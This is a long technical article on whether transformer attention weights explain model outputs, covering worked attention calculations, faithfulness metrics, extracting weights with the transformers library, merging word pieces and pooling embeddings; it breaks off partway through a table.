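# Reading token-level explanations from transformer attention weights

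## Attention weights, and what counts as an explanation

Nearly all current language models are transformers, neural networks that hold one vector for each position in a text. A transformer repeatedly updates these vectors by mixing them with one another, an operation called attention. For each position, the network computes numbers called attention weights, which sum to one and determine how much every position in the text contributes to the mix. Anyone who can run the model on their own machine can print these weights beside the words.

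Whether a large attention weight on a word explains a model's output depends on how the network uses the weights and on what the reader means by an explanation. For example, someone who finds a large weight on "waste" at the position where a model classifies a film review as negative will readily conclude that "waste" caused the classification, but the weight alone doesn't establish this.

### Tokens, layers and heads

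A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. In *BERT*, Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018) gave Google's model of the same name a vocabulary of 30,000 tokens. A rare word may be split into several tokens, each with its own attention weights. BERT also adds a classification token at the start of every input and a separator token to divide, for example, a question from the passage meant to answer it. These added tokens take part in attention like all the others.

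The model looks up a vector for each token, called its embedding, and adds information about the token's place in the sequence. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, each with an attention step and a small feed-forward network. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) describes attention as moving and processing information between positions, and the feed-forward network as working within one position. Each layer outputs a vector for each position, called a contextual embedding. After a few layers, the vector at the position of "bank" may also contain a good deal of information about "river".

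A residual connection around each of a layer's two parts adds that part's input to its output. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017), which introduced the transformer, gives this as x + Sublayer(x), followed by a normalisation. A position therefore keeps its earlier content even when all its attention weight is on other positions, and the weights don't show this.

Each attention step also runs as several parallel copies, called heads, each with its own learned parameters and attention weights. The smaller BERT has 12 layers of 12 heads, so it produces 144 tables of weights for a single text. The larger one has 24 layers of 16 heads and produces 384. A picture of "the attention" in a sentence is always a selection from these tables or an average over them.

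### One attention step by hand

When an attention head processes the text "the cat slept", it computes three vectors at each position from the current embedding: a query, a key and a value. To update "slept", it takes the dot product of the query at "slept" with the key at every position, which is large when the two vectors point the same way. It then divides each dot product by the square root of d, the number of entries in each query or key vector, to get an attention score. With d = 4 and dot products of 4, 2 and 0, the scores are 2, 1 and 0.

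A function called softmax turns scores into weights. It raises e to the power of each score and divides each result by the total, here 7.389 + 2.718 + 1 = 11.107. The head then multiplies each value vector by its weight and adds up the products.

| Token | Score | e to the score | Weight | Value vector | Weight × value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| cat | 2 | 7.389 | 0.665 | (1, 0) | (0.665, 0) |
| slept | 1 | 2.718 | 0.245 | (0, 1) | (0, 0.245) |
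| the | 0 | 1.000 | 0.090 | (3, 1) | (0.270, 0.090) |
| Output | | | 1.000 | | (0.935, 0.335) |

Vaswani and colleagues stack the queries, keys and values of all positions into matrices Q, K and V and write the whole step as one formula:

$$\text{Attention}(Q,K,V)=\text{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt{d}}\right)V$$

The softmax part is a square table with one row for each position that attends and one column for each position it attends to. The weights in the example form the row for "slept". The model then concatenates the outputs of all heads and multiplies them by another learned matrix to produce a single vector per position.

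The division by √d is meant to help training. If the components of a query and a key are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1, their dot product has variance d, so vectors with more components tend to give more extreme scores. Vaswani and colleagues suspected that extreme scores push softmax into a range where it hardly responds to changes in the scores, which stalls learning. Without the division, the example's weights would be 0.867, 0.117 and 0.016.

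Softmax also limits what we can infer from a weight. It depends only on the differences between scores, so scores of 102, 101 and 100 would give exactly the weights in the table. A weight of 0.665 therefore means that "cat" matched better than the other two tokens, though it may still have matched badly. Since each row has to sum to one, a head must assign all its weight even when no token is useful, and it often assigns most of it to the first token or a separator, which researchers call an attention sink. The output also depends on the value vectors that the weights multiply. If the value vector of "the" were ten times as long, "the" would contribute most to the output despite having the smallest weight, which is why some methods correct the weights for the values.

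Models differ in which positions a row may cover. In BERT, every position can attend to the whole text, before and after it. In GPT-style models, which generate text from left to right, a position can attend only to itself and to earlier tokens. A causal mask enforces this by setting the score of every later position to minus infinity, which softmax turns into a weight of zero. The numbers for "slept" hold for either design because "slept" comes last. The row for "cat" could include "slept" in BERT but not in GPT. *Adapting Decoder-Based Language Models for Diverse Encoder Downstream Tasks* (2025) describes a hybrid, the prefix mask of Google's T5, which allows attention in both directions within an initial stretch of text and keeps the rest causal.

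Devlin and colleagues matched the smaller BERT in size to OpenAI's first GPT and called the two nearly identical in architecture apart from the mask. Their training also differed, since BERT learned to fill in hidden tokens and GPT to predict the next one. *Seq vs Seq* (2025) presents pairs of models that differ only in mask and training objective, and notes that BERT-style models have largely lost ground to GPT-style ones. This shift matters to anyone applying methods from the BERT years, because a zero above the diagonal of a GPT-style table comes from the mask and gives no information about the words. Early words also have less context to draw on, and *Technical Manual for a Toolkit for Measuring Contextual Individuation* (2026) warns that a word that seems insensitive to context in a causal model may simply be near the start of its sentence.

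### From word alignment to explanation

Attention came from machine translation. Earlier neural translators encoded the source sentence as a single fixed-length vector and translated from that, and quality fell as sentences grew longer. Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio (2014), in *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate*, instead kept one vector per source word. For each word of the translation, their model computed weights over the source positions and took the weighted sum of the vectors. On English-to-French translation, this raised the BLEU score, a measure of overlap with reference translations, from 17.82 to 26.75 for models trained on sentences of up to 50 words.

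Bahdanau and colleagues interpreted each weight as the probability that a given French word was aligned to, or translated from, a given English word, and they plotted the weights as a grid. Most of the high weights lay along the diagonal. The order correctly reversed at "European Economic Area", where "zone" aligned with "Area" and the next two French words aligned with "Economic" and then "European". The article in "l'homme" had weight on both "the" and "man", which makes sense because the form of a French article depends on its noun.

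This reading was safer then than it later became, because there was only one grid to look at and anyone who knew both languages could check it against known word correspondences. Even so, a weight on the fourth source position did not apply to the fourth word alone. The vector at each position came from a network that had processed the whole sentence in both directions, so it summarised the sentence with an emphasis on nearby words.

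Researchers continued to read attention weights as explanations in the transformer, which lacks both earlier safeguards. It applies attention many times within one text, and a dictionary can't be used to check which words should attend to which. Vaswani and colleagues suggested that self-attention might have the side benefit of making models more interpretable, and they printed examples of heads that seemed to follow the syntax of a sentence. *A General Survey on Attention Mechanisms in Deep Learning* (Brauwers and Frasincar, 2022) still described each weight as a direct indication of how important one vector is relative to the others, although researchers had been disputing since 2019 whether attention weights count as explanations.

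### Two meanings of "query token"

The word "query" causes confusion because people also use it for what a user types into a search box. "Query token" can mean either the attending position, whose query vector the head compares with the keys, or a word in the user's question. Calling the first a "query position" and the second a "question token" avoids the ambiguity.

Suppose a prompt contains a long document and the question "Who wrote Emma?" The question tokens are "who", "wrote", "Emma" and the question mark, but every position in the prompt is a query position, including every comma in the document, because each one computes a query vector in each head. Someone who wants to know "what the query attends to" could print the attention rows for the question tokens or the row for the last position, from which a GPT-style model generates its answer, and the results can differ. If the question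 comes before the document in a GPT-style model, the question tokens have no weight on the document.

The literature uses "query" in both senses. Brauwers and Frasincar introduce the query vector as something that can be read literally as a question. The two senses coincide in the question-answering models of *Attention is not Explanation* (Jain and Wallace, 2019), because the only query is one vector that represents the user's whole question. *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention* (Dangal and Shakya, 2026) instead samples 30 query positions at random from Wikipedia passages, where there is no user question.

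### Relation, transfer and cause

A reader who points to a large weight between two words may be making any of three claims, and they need different evidence.

The weakest claim is that the model relates the two words. In the film review, this means that in a particular head the query at the classifying position matched the key at "waste" better than it matched most other keys. The weight is good evidence for this because it is computed from that match, but it doesn't show what the match was about. Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, trace high scores to features that line up between query and key, and say that the field still lacks tools to explain why a model attends to a particular token. One text is also not enough to characterise a head. According to the introduction to HeadVis, a viewer for attention heads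 on Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread, a head's behaviour on a specific dataset can look quite different from its behaviour on text in general.

A stronger claim is that information moved from one position to the other. This depends on the value vectors too, since a large weight on a short value vector transfers little. The information at a position may also have come from other tokens. In a middle layer, the vector at "waste" is a contextual embedding, which may already contain information from "what a" and "of time", or about the tone of the previous sentence.

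People usually care about the claim that the word caused the output, meaning that the model would have answered differently if "waste" had been absent. That claim is about the entire network, including all its heads, feed-forward parts and residual connections. Jain and Wallace pointed out that work using attention as an explanation tended to assume, without a formal test, that it was one. Singh (2026) states the current view in *Not All Attention Is Equal* that being able to observe attention weights is not the same as having a faithful causal explanation.

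Dangal and Shakya found that increasing the attention weight on certain tokens did not improve models' use of context overall. They added a bonus to the attention scores of articles, prepositions and punctuation marks in every head and layer, and measured a 16 to 24 percent rise in the weight on these tokens at a distance of five tokens. GPT-2 and a one-billion-parameter LLaMA model showed no effect, a larger LLaMA showed early signs of harm, and in OPT-1.3B gains and losses roughly cancelled. All of these models are small, and the LLaMA runs used only two random seeds. Because the bonus was applied uniformly to every head, the experiment also can't rule out that the weights of some particular head matter a great deal. The results do count against the general rule that a token with more attention has more useful influence on the output.

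### Faithful and plausible explanations

An explanation is plausible if it convinces people, and faithful if it accurately reflects how the model reached its output. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, argued for keeping the two separate. In their example, a judge sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend and an explanation for it. If the explanation is persuasive but wrong about the model, the judge may be worse off than with no explanation.

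Jacovi and Goldberg also describe an imaginary system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would soon do better with these highlights, because the sensible-looking ones accompany correct answers, but they would learn nothing about how the model works. So neither helpfulness to users nor agreement with human judgement can establish faithfulness. People who could tell by looking whether an explanation was faithful would already understand the model. Jacovi and Goldberg add that faithfulness should be a matter of degree, since any explanation simplifies and someone will always find an input on which it fails. Faithfulness also depends on what the explanation is supposed to describe. The same heat map can be accurate about which positions matched in one head and badly wrong about which words caused the answer.

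To test explanations without relying on human judgement, researchers check them against the model itself. The simplest test is ablation, which removes or masks part of the input or the model and measures how the output changes. Leave-one-out ablation does this to a single token. If the probability of "negative" falls from 0.90 to 0.60 without "waste", that token scores 0.30. *Explainability for Large Language Models* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2023) notes that the method treats words as independent. In a review that calls a film "dull and tedious", each adjective may score near zero because the other remains.

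An input gradient measures how strongly the output would respond to a tiny change in a token's embedding, without deleting the token. It is the derivative of the output with respect to that embedding, ∂f/∂x, reduced to one number per token. When a model is already almost certain, its output may barely respond to small changes in any token's embedding, including that of the token responsible for the certainty.

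Two further measures test a whole set of tokens at once. DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, a benchmark for explanations of language models, start from the probability m(x) that a model gives its predicted answer on the full text x, and from the set r of tokens that an explanation marks as important:

$$\text{comprehensiveness}=m(x)-m(x\setminus r)\qquad \text{sufficiency}=m(x)-m(r)$$

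Comprehensiveness is the drop in the model's output when the tokens marked as important are removed, and sufficiency is the drop when only those tokens are kept. Suppose m(x) is 0.90, and the model gives 0.30 without the marked tokens and 0.85 with only them. Comprehensiveness is then 0.60 and sufficiency is 0.05. Both are good results, because a good explanation has high comprehensiveness and low sufficiency. Some later variants reverse the sufficiency scale, including the one in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (Huang and Chan, 2026), where higher is better. The paper also repeats a standard objection to deletion, which is that a text with tokens missing is unlike anything the model saw in training, so part of the change in output may be a reaction to the damage.

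None of these measures is a neutral standard. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, conclude that every method of dividing a prediction among input features relies on assumptions, such as what it means for a word to be absent. They cite a comparison of six methods in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5.

The measures can still distinguish words that look right to people from words that affect the model's output. On film reviews, DeYoung and colleagues ranked words by attention weight, by gradient and by LIME, a method that fits a simple model to the outputs for many altered copies of the text. Attention agreed best with the words that human annotators had marked, scoring 0.417, followed by gradients at 0.385, LIME at 0.280 and random rankings at 0.259. The three methods ranked in the opposite order on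 comprehensiveness, with LIME at 0.187, gradients at 0.142 and attention at 0.129, against 0.058 for random rankings. The attention in that test was a single layer on top of BERT and a recurrent network, which is much simpler than the 144 attention tables inside BERT.

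## Getting the weights out of a model and merging word pieces into words

Anyone can extract attention weights from an open-weight model, one whose developer has published its learned parameters. Most people use Hugging Face's transformers library. The code below loads a small Llama model, runs it on "the cat slept" and selects one head's table of attention weights.

```python
from transformers import AutoModelForCausalLM, AutoTokenizer

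name = "meta-llama/Llama-3.2-1B"
tokenizer = AutoTokenizer.from_pretrained(name)
model = AutoModelForCausalLM.from_pretrained(name, attn_implementation="eager")

inputs = tokenizer("the cat slept", return_tensors="pt")
outputs = model(**inputs, output_attentions=True)
table = outputs.attentions[5][0, 3]   # sixth layer, first text, fourth head
```

According to Hugging Face's *Model outputs*, setting `output_attentions=True` makes the model return one array per layer. Each array has four dimensions: the text's index in the batch, the head, the attending position and the position it attends to. For a single text, the combined arrays have the shape layers × heads × positions × positions. They contain the attention weights after the softmax, so each row should sum to one.

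It is worth checking those sums and, for a GPT-style model, that every weight above the diagonal is zero. The row labels should come from the tokenizer, since splitting the text at spaces gives the wrong count. Llama's tokenizer adds a token at the start, so the table for "the cat slept" has more than three rows.

### Why fast code never stores the table

Hugging Face's *Attention backends* lists several programs that perform the same attention computation. The code uses `"eager"` because that program writes the full table of weights to memory. Faster programs such as FlashAttention work through the table in small blocks that fit into the processor's on-chip memory, and they never hold the finished weights.

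The earlier worked example shows how this is possible. The scores at "slept" were 0 for "the", 2 for "cat" and 1 for "slept". Suppose the program handles "the" and "cat" first. It adds up their exponentials, 1 + 7.389 = 8.389, and their value vectors multiplied by those exponentials, which gives (10.389, 1). It then discards both scores. When it reaches "slept", the running total rises to 11.107 and the running vector to (10.389, 3.718). Dividing the vector by the total gives (0.935, 0.335), the same output as before. The weight of "cat", 0.665, never appeared, because it depends on a total that the program only knew after it had thrown the score away. (Real code also rescales the running sums so that large exponentials don't overflow.)

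A model that runs on a fast backend therefore has no weights to return, and the request may produce an empty entry for every layer. Switching to eager solves this at a price in memory. For a model with 32 layers and 32 heads, the shape of Llama 3 8B, a text of 8,192 tokens at 2 bytes per weight needs

$$32\times 32\times 8192^2\times 2\ \text{bytes}\approx 137\ \text{GB}$$

The model's parameters take about 16 GB at the same precision. Doubling the length of the text quadruples the size of the table. This problem did not arise in much of the early research because the texts were short. *What Does BERT Look At?* (Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues, 2019) used segments of at most 128 tokens, for which all 144 of BERT's tables fit in under 5 MB.

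Returning the attention weights also adds little time for short texts. In a benchmark for *Faster and thread-safe check_model_inputs implementation* (2026), a change to the transformers library, Llama 3 8B took 0.0333 seconds on two texts of 56 tokens without returning internal values and 0.0341 seconds with the attention weights. We can infer little from this about long documents, because a text of 8,192 tokens is 146 times as long and its attention table is about 21,000 times as large.

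### Keeping only the needed rows

Few questions require the whole table. Explaining one generated token requires only one row per head, which in the example is 1,024 rows of 8,192 weights, or 17 MB.

With a GPT-style model, the simplest way to get that row is to process the text in two steps. The model first processes everything except the last token with a fast backend and stores the keys and values, as it does when generating text. The user then switches the backend with `set_attn_implementation("eager")`, which doesn't require reloading the model, and passes in the last token with the stored keys and values. Only one position computes a query, so each head returns a single row. The same method works for a question at the end of a long document. The rows for a 20-token question take about 336 MB.

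Extracting rows from the middle of a text, or from a BERT-style model, calls for a custom attention function. Hugging Face lets users register one that returns weights alongside the output. The function can let the fast code compute the output and separately compute the softmax for the chosen rows. If the user doesn't register a matching mask function under the same name, the library passes no mask. A GPT-style model may then attend to later tokens without any error message. Checking that the attention weights above the diagonal are zero can reveal this.

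A cruder remedy is to process one layer at a time, save the wanted rows and delete the rest. In the example, this still needs 4.3 GB at a time, because eager code builds each layer's full table before any rows can be deleted.

### Models that have no full table

Many open-weight models of 2026 have layers for which no full table of attention weights exists under any backend. Developers have replaced full attention in these layers with various methods that use fewer computing resources on long texts.

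A linear attention layer compresses the text so far into a fixed-size summary, which it updates with each token. It applies the query to this summary, so it produces no row of softmax weights over earlier tokens. A sparse attention layer uses an indexer, a small scoring component, to select some of the earlier tokens or blocks, and computes attention weights only over that selection. A sliding-window layer computes ordinary weights, but only over the most recent tokens.

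Qwen, Alibaba's model team, describes Qwen3.5 4B as three linear layers followed by one full attention layer, repeated eight times. LMSYS's *Qwen3.8-Flash-Next* (2026) notes that this mix of layers continued through Qwen3.8. The model Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, an early preview of the Qwen4 design, then replaced the full attention with sparse attention. The research firm SemiAnalysis lists its 48 layers as 36 linear and 12 sparse. The other entries in the table come from Hugging Face's release notes for September and October 2026, collected in Releasebot's *transformers Updates & Release Notes* (2026).

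| Model | Pattern of layers | Layers with a full table |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 4B | 3 linear, 1 full | 8 of 32 |
| Kimi Linear | mostly linear | every fourth |
| Ling 3.0 Flash | 5 linear, 1 full | one in six |
| Kolibri 1 | 4 sliding-window, 1 full | 10 of 50 |
| Flint | mostly sliding-window (previous 512 tokens) | a minority |
| Hy4-Preview | sparse | none on long texts |
| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | 3 linear, 1 sparse | none |

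The attention weights of Qwen3.5 4B cover only 8 of its 32 layers and don't show what the other 24 passed between positions. In Kolibri 1, a distant word has zero weight in 40 layers, regardless of its meaning.

Sparse layers are harder to read than they look, because the indexer selects which tokens can receive any weight before attention is computed. In Hy4-Preview, some layers also reuse an earlier layer's selection, so several layers may give the same word no weight because of a single selection. Hugging Face's documentation for *DeepSeek-V4* describes layers that pool neighbouring tokens before attention. A weight in such a layer belongs to a group of tokens, and the weight alone doesn't show how to divide it among them.

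Outsiders can't extract attention weights from closed models, which developers offer only as a service that returns text. *VISTA* (Ahmed, Selvaraj and colleagues, 2026) gives this need for internal access as a reason to avoid attention, and proposes a method that works for any model. It adds up the vectors of all the words in a prompt, then removes one word at a time and measures how much the sum changes. The vectors come from GloVe, a fixed dictionary of word vectors, so a prompt's scores would be the same for every language model and can't explain what any particular one did. Running an open model on the same prompt has a similar weakness, since its weights describe the open model and not the closed one.

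### Which row to read

A GPT-style model generates each token from the vector at the preceding position, so the attention row for a generated token is the row at that preceding position. If the model answers "Who wrote Emma?" with "Jane Austen", and each name is one token, the row for "Jane" is the last row of the prompt and the row for "Austen" is the one at "Jane". The row at "Austen" shows what the model attended to when it predicted the next token. Using a token's own row by mistake is easy to do and hard to notice, because that row also tends to have weight on sensible words.

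In a chat model, the right row for the first word of the answer is still the one at the last position of the prompt, even though that position usually holds a formatting token that marks the start of the model's turn. In a BERT-style classifier, the prediction normally comes from the vector at the classification token, so the right row is that token's. When BERT fills in a hidden word, the right row is the one at the hidden word's position.

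Even the correct row shows only which tokens the predicting position attended to directly. It omits any information about "Emma" that reached that position through another token.

### What averaging over heads and layers hides

Even a single row has a separate version for each head in each layer, which makes 1,024 versions in the example above. The usual shortcut is to average them, but this can reverse the ranking of the words.

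Averaging over heads dilutes the weights of a specialised head with those of heads that do something else. If one head in a layer of 12 puts a weight of 0.90 on "book" and the other eleven put 0.02 on it, the average for "book" is 0.093. A comma that receives 0.15 from every head averages 0.15 and ranks higher, although no head attended to it strongly. Real heads do specialise in this way. Clark and colleagues found a head in BERT's eighth layer that, from the direct object of a verb, gives the most weight to the correct verb 86.8 percent of the time. Always guessing the word at the best fixed distance is right 40.0 percent of the time. No head was good at grammar in general. The best one found 34.5 percent of all grammatical links, against 26.3 percent for a rule that always picks the next word. In BERT's middle layers, more than half of all the weight also goes to the separator token.

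Averaging over layers also combines weights on different content, because a position's vector takes in more context with each layer. Some of BERT's early heads put no more than about a tenth of their weight on any one word, which flattens the average further.

It is safer to keep the heads apart and choose among them with a test. Liu and Wu (2026), in *A Hierarchical and Attentional Analysis of Argument Structure Constructions in BERT*, did this with 800 sentences from fiction, 200 for each of four sentence patterns, such as "she gave him a book" and "he fought his way to the top". In every head of every layer, they added up the weight that a given word, for example the object, received from the rest of the sentence. They then measured how well this sum separated two patterns a and b:

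$$\text{FDR}=\frac{(\text{mean}_a-\text{mean}_b)^2}{\text{variance}_a+\text{variance}_b}$$

If the object receives 1.2 on average in one pattern and 0.8 in the other, with a variance of 0.04 in each, the ratio is 0.16 / 0.08 = 2. Liu and Wu measured each head separately, averaged these ratios over pairs of patterns, and concluded that attention distinguished the patterns mainly through the verb and its object. A high ratio means that a head's weights vary with the pattern, but it doesn't show that BERT uses those weights to recognise the pattern. The best of 144 heads will have a high ratio partly by luck, so anyone who picks a head this way should confirm the choice on new sentences.

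### Merging word pieces into words

The tables so far have one row and column per token, while most readers want words. About 8 percent of the words in Clark and colleagues' data were split into pieces. Their rule for merging them is to sum the attention going to the pieces of a word and average the attention coming from them. For two words A and B, where A has |A| pieces, the merged weight from A to B is

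$$W_{AB}=\frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{i\in A}\ \sum_{j\in B}a_{ij}$$

Suppose a BERT-style model reads "clear interpretability" as three tokens and one head produces these weights:

| From / to | clear | interpret | ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| clear | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| interpret | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| ability | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.2 |

Summing the last two columns turns the rows into (0.5, 0.5), (0.2, 0.8) and (0.4, 0.6). Averaging the last two rows then gives the table for words:

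| From / to | clear | interpretability |
|---|---|---|
| clear | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| interpretability | 0.3 | 0.7 |

Merging word pieces means summing their columns but averaging their rows, because the softmax makes each row total one. Within a row, the weights on "interpret" and "ability" are shares of the same total, so they can be added. Adding the rows for "interpret" and "ability" would give the word a total of two. Averaging the columns would leave the row for "clear" at (0.5, 0.25), with a quarter of its weight missing.

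Liu and Wu simplified their embeddings by representing a split word by its first piece. Doing the same with attention weights would drop the "ability" column.

Summing favours words with many pieces. If a head spread its weight evenly over the three tokens, "interpretability" would get two thirds and "clear" one third. Rare words are split more often than common ones, so they tend to look important. To compare words, a reader can divide each sum by the number of pieces in the word, but the rows then no longer add up to one.

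Averaging the rows also hides differences between the pieces. Here, "ability" gave "clear" twice the weight that "interpret" did. In a GPT-style model, the pieces also differ because only the last one can attend to the whole word. Explaining a single generated token avoids the problem because it uses one row, so only the columns need merging.

Tables of attention weights can include or omit special tokens. When Clark and colleagues looked for the word with the most weight, they ignored the classification and separator tokens, and found that this changed little for most heads. Anyone who omits these tokens and rescales the rows to sum to one should also report how much weight they removed. Otherwise, a row with 95 percent of its weight on the separator can look like a strong preference for one of two words that shared the remaining 5 percent.

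### Why early tokens collect more weight

People often add up a column of the table to see how much attention a word receives from the whole text. In a GPT-style model, this total is higher for early words even if every position spreads its attention evenly, because the causal mask lets every position attend to the first token but only the last position attend to the last token.

The size of the effect is easy to calculate for a head that spreads its weight evenly over everything it can see. Row i then gives 1/i to each of its i visible positions, and in a text of n tokens the column for position j adds up to

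$$E_j=\sum_{i=j}^{n}\frac{1}{i}$$

With even attention, the first token in a text of 8,192 tokens would receive a total weight of 9.6 and a token in the middle 0.69. Dividing each column total by E<sub>j</sub> corrects for this difference, so a result of 1 means that the token received exactly what even attention would have given it. Dividing by the number of rows that can attend to the token isn't enough, because early rows spread their weight over fewer positions and early tokens would still score higher.

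Here is the calculation for a made-up head and a text of five tokens:

| Position | Rows that can see it | Total under even attention | Total in this head | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 2.283 | 2.60 | 1.14 |
| 2 | 4 | 1.283 | 0.70 | 0.55 |
| 3 | 3 | 0.783 | 1.20 | 1.53 |
| 4 | 2 | 0.450 | 0.35 | 0.78 |
| 5 | 1 | 0.200 | 0.15 | 0.75 |

The first token's total is more than twice the third's, but the third stands out more after correcting for the mask. In real models, the first token often keeps a very high ratio even after this correction because it serves as an attention sink.

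Within one row, the mask gives no visible token an advantage, so an explanation of a single prediction needs no such correction. Weights from rows of different lengths are not directly comparable, because the even share in row i is 1/i. A weight of 0.1 is half the even share in row 5 and a hundred times the even share in row 1,000. In a sliding-window layer, once i exceeds the window length, the even share is 1 divided by that length. BERT's rows all cover the whole text, so every column has the same expected total of 1.

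The correction also works for words split into pieces. Dividing the sum of the pieces' actual totals by the sum of their expected totals removes the advantages a word gets from having many pieces and from coming early.

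## Getting an embedding for each word, and checking that it still represents the word

A word's embedding can be the contextual embedding at its position after some layer, or the output of a single head, which was (0.935, 0.335) for "slept" in the first worked example. Attention weights can't serve as the embedding because they are only the proportions in which a head mixes the value vectors.

In the transformers library, contextual embeddings take one extra argument:

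```python
outputs = model(**inputs, output_hidden_states=True)
vectors = outputs.hidden_states[6][0]   # after the sixth layer, first text
```

Entry 0 of `hidden_states` holds the input embeddings, so entry 6 holds the vectors after the sixth layer. `attentions` has no entry for the embeddings, so `attentions[6]` holds the weights that the seventh layer uses to mix the vectors in `hidden_states[6]`. Anyone who combines the two lists should therefore pair entries with the same index.

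The library doesn't return the outputs of single heads, but a hook, a function that PyTorch runs whenever a chosen part of the model runs, can save them. In the smaller BERT, a head's output has 64 numbers per position and the contextual embedding has 768. Most people use the contextual embedding because it also keeps earlier content through the residual connections, while a head's output contains only what that head collected.

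### Combining the pieces of a word

When the tokenizer splits a word, each piece has its own vector, and the user has to reduce these vectors to one. Suppose "interpret" has the vector (4, 0), "ability" has (1, 2) and the separate word "clear" has (1, 1). In the earlier table for "clear interpretability", the column for "interpret" added up to 1.3 and the column for "ability" to 0.6. Attention-weighted pooling would give the two pieces weights of 1.3 / 1.9 = 0.68 and 0.6 / 1.9 = 0.32.

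| Rule | Vector for "interpretability" | Cosine similarity to "clear" |
|---|---|---|
| First piece | (4, 0) | 0.71 |
| Last piece | (1, 2) | 0.95 |
| Mean | (2.5, 1) | 0.92 |
| Attention-weighted | (3.05, 0.63) | 0.84 |

Cosine similarity is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. "Interpretability" looks very close to "clear" or only moderately close, depending only on which rule is used.

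Taking the first piece, as Liu and Wu did, is simple and common. Devlin and colleagues used the same rule to recognise names. It is defensible in BERT, where the first piece can attend to the rest of the word, but it can lose a lot. Ács, Kádár and Kornai (2021), in *Subword Pooling Makes a Difference*, compared nine rules in nine languages. They trained small classifiers on pooled vectors from the sixth layer of two multilingual models. These are some of their scores, in percent, for a multilingual version of BERT:

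| Task | First piece | Last piece | Mean | Learned weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Case of Finnish nouns | 33.0 | 90.7 | 88.1 | 93.9 |
| Gender of Czech adjectives | 41.5 | 77.1 | 63.0 | 75.6 |
| Form of English verbs | 83.7 | 91.2 | 89.7 | 90.7 |
| English parts of speech | 95.5 | 95.7 | 96.0 | 95.8 |
| English names | 91.0 | 90.7 | 91.2 | 90.8 |

Finnish marks case at the end of the word, and the tokenizer split 67 percent of Finnish words but only 14 percent of English ones. For English, the rule matters little unless the question is about word endings or the text has many rare words. The mean is a reasonable default because it needs no training and never did much worse than the best rule in English. Ács and colleagues recommend trying at least three rules, which is good advice for any result that depends on split words.

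A small network trained for each task produced the "learned weights" in the table. It usually gave the last piece the highest weight. Researchers call this attention pooling, although it doesn't use the language model's own attention weights. *Impact of Subword Pooling Strategy on Cross-lingual Event Detection* (2023) uses the same name for a method with a learned query vector.

Pooling by the model's own weights, so that tokens the model attends to more count for more, has less support. *PoolBench* (Agarwal, 2026) tested it with three GPT-style models on whole passages, mostly of 300 to 500 tokens. It measured the probability that a classifier scores a passage with a given property, such as an academic tone, above one without it. This was 0.7702 for attention-weighted pooling and 0.7700 for the plain mean. Attention weighting was slightly better for Llama and Mistral and slightly worse for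 Gemma, but every difference was far below the 0.05 that the benchmark was designed to detect. Results could differ for pieces within a word, but there is reason to expect worse ones in GPT-style models, because their column totals tend to favour early tokens and therefore a word's first piece, which is encoded without access to the later ones.

For GPT-style models, the last piece is the better choice because only it can attend to the whole word. *From Tokens to Words* (2024) found that the representation of a split word emerges at its last token. *Inside the LLM Word Factory* (2026) intervened on the models' internal vectors and found that the pieces are merged mainly in the early layers of every architecture it tested. A mean over pieces would mix the merged vector with vectors from positions where the model had not yet seen the whole word.

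Some people use a word's row of attention weights as its profile instead of using its vector. This can help show which words in one text a head treats alike. It works poorly as an embedding because each entry belongs to a position in that text. The fourth number might refer to "river" in one sentence and to a comma in the next, and longer texts give longer rows. To compare profiles across texts, one has to replace positions with categories, such as the weight on the verb, on the object and on the word itself. Even then, the profile shows only how the head's attention was distributed and omits the information the head took from those positions.

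### Recovering the word from its vector

All these methods assume that the vector at a word's position still represents that word. Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *On Identifiability in Transformers*, pointed out that researchers often rely on this assumption without checking it. Researchers rely on it when they label the rows and columns of a deep layer's attention table with words, add up the attention to one position over several layers, or train a classifier on a word's vector to see what the model knows about the word.

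Brunner and colleagues tested the assumption on the smaller BERT, using 21,723 tokens from 408 examples in a collection of news paraphrases. For each layer, they trained a linear map to recover a token's input embedding from its contextual embedding. They counted a token as identified if the map's output was closer to that token's input embedding than to any other input embedding in the same example. The training and test tokens came from different examples.

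After the twelfth and last layer, the map still identified 93 percent of tokens. Guessing would succeed 1.7 percent of the time, since the examples averaged 58 tokens. A small neural network did about as well as the linear map. Without a map, the lookup worked well up to layer 4 and then got steadily worse, so later layers still held the information about the word, but in a different form. A map trained on layer 1 identified fewer than 70 percent of tokens in layers 11 and 12, whereas one trained on layer 12 worked even better on earlier layers.

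This was a fairly easy test, because the lookup chose among only a few dozen tokens. Identifying the word from BERT's full vocabulary would mean choosing among 30,000. The input embeddings also encode position, which could help identify a token without any information about the word itself. Brunner and colleagues doubt that position explains the result, because earlier work found that BERT discards much of the position information after layer 3.

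### How much of the vector comes from its own word

A vector can identify its word and still consist mostly of context. To measure the mixture, Brunner and colleagues introduced Hidden Token Attribution. It uses gradients, as some explanations of a model's output do, but applies them to the vectors inside the model. For the vector e at position j after layer l, the share of input token i is

$$c^{\,l}_{i,j}=\frac{\left\lVert \partial e^{\,l}_j/\partial x_i\right\rVert}{\sum_k \left\lVert \partial e^{\,l}_j/\partial x_k\right\rVert}$$

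The numerator measures how strongly the vector responds to a tiny change in the input embedding of token i. The denominator adds up the responses to all tokens, so the shares sum to one. If the vector at "slept" responds with a strength of 5 to "slept", 3 to "cat" and 2 to "the", its own word has a share of 0.5.

| Layer | Median share of the position's own token | Positions where another token has a larger share |
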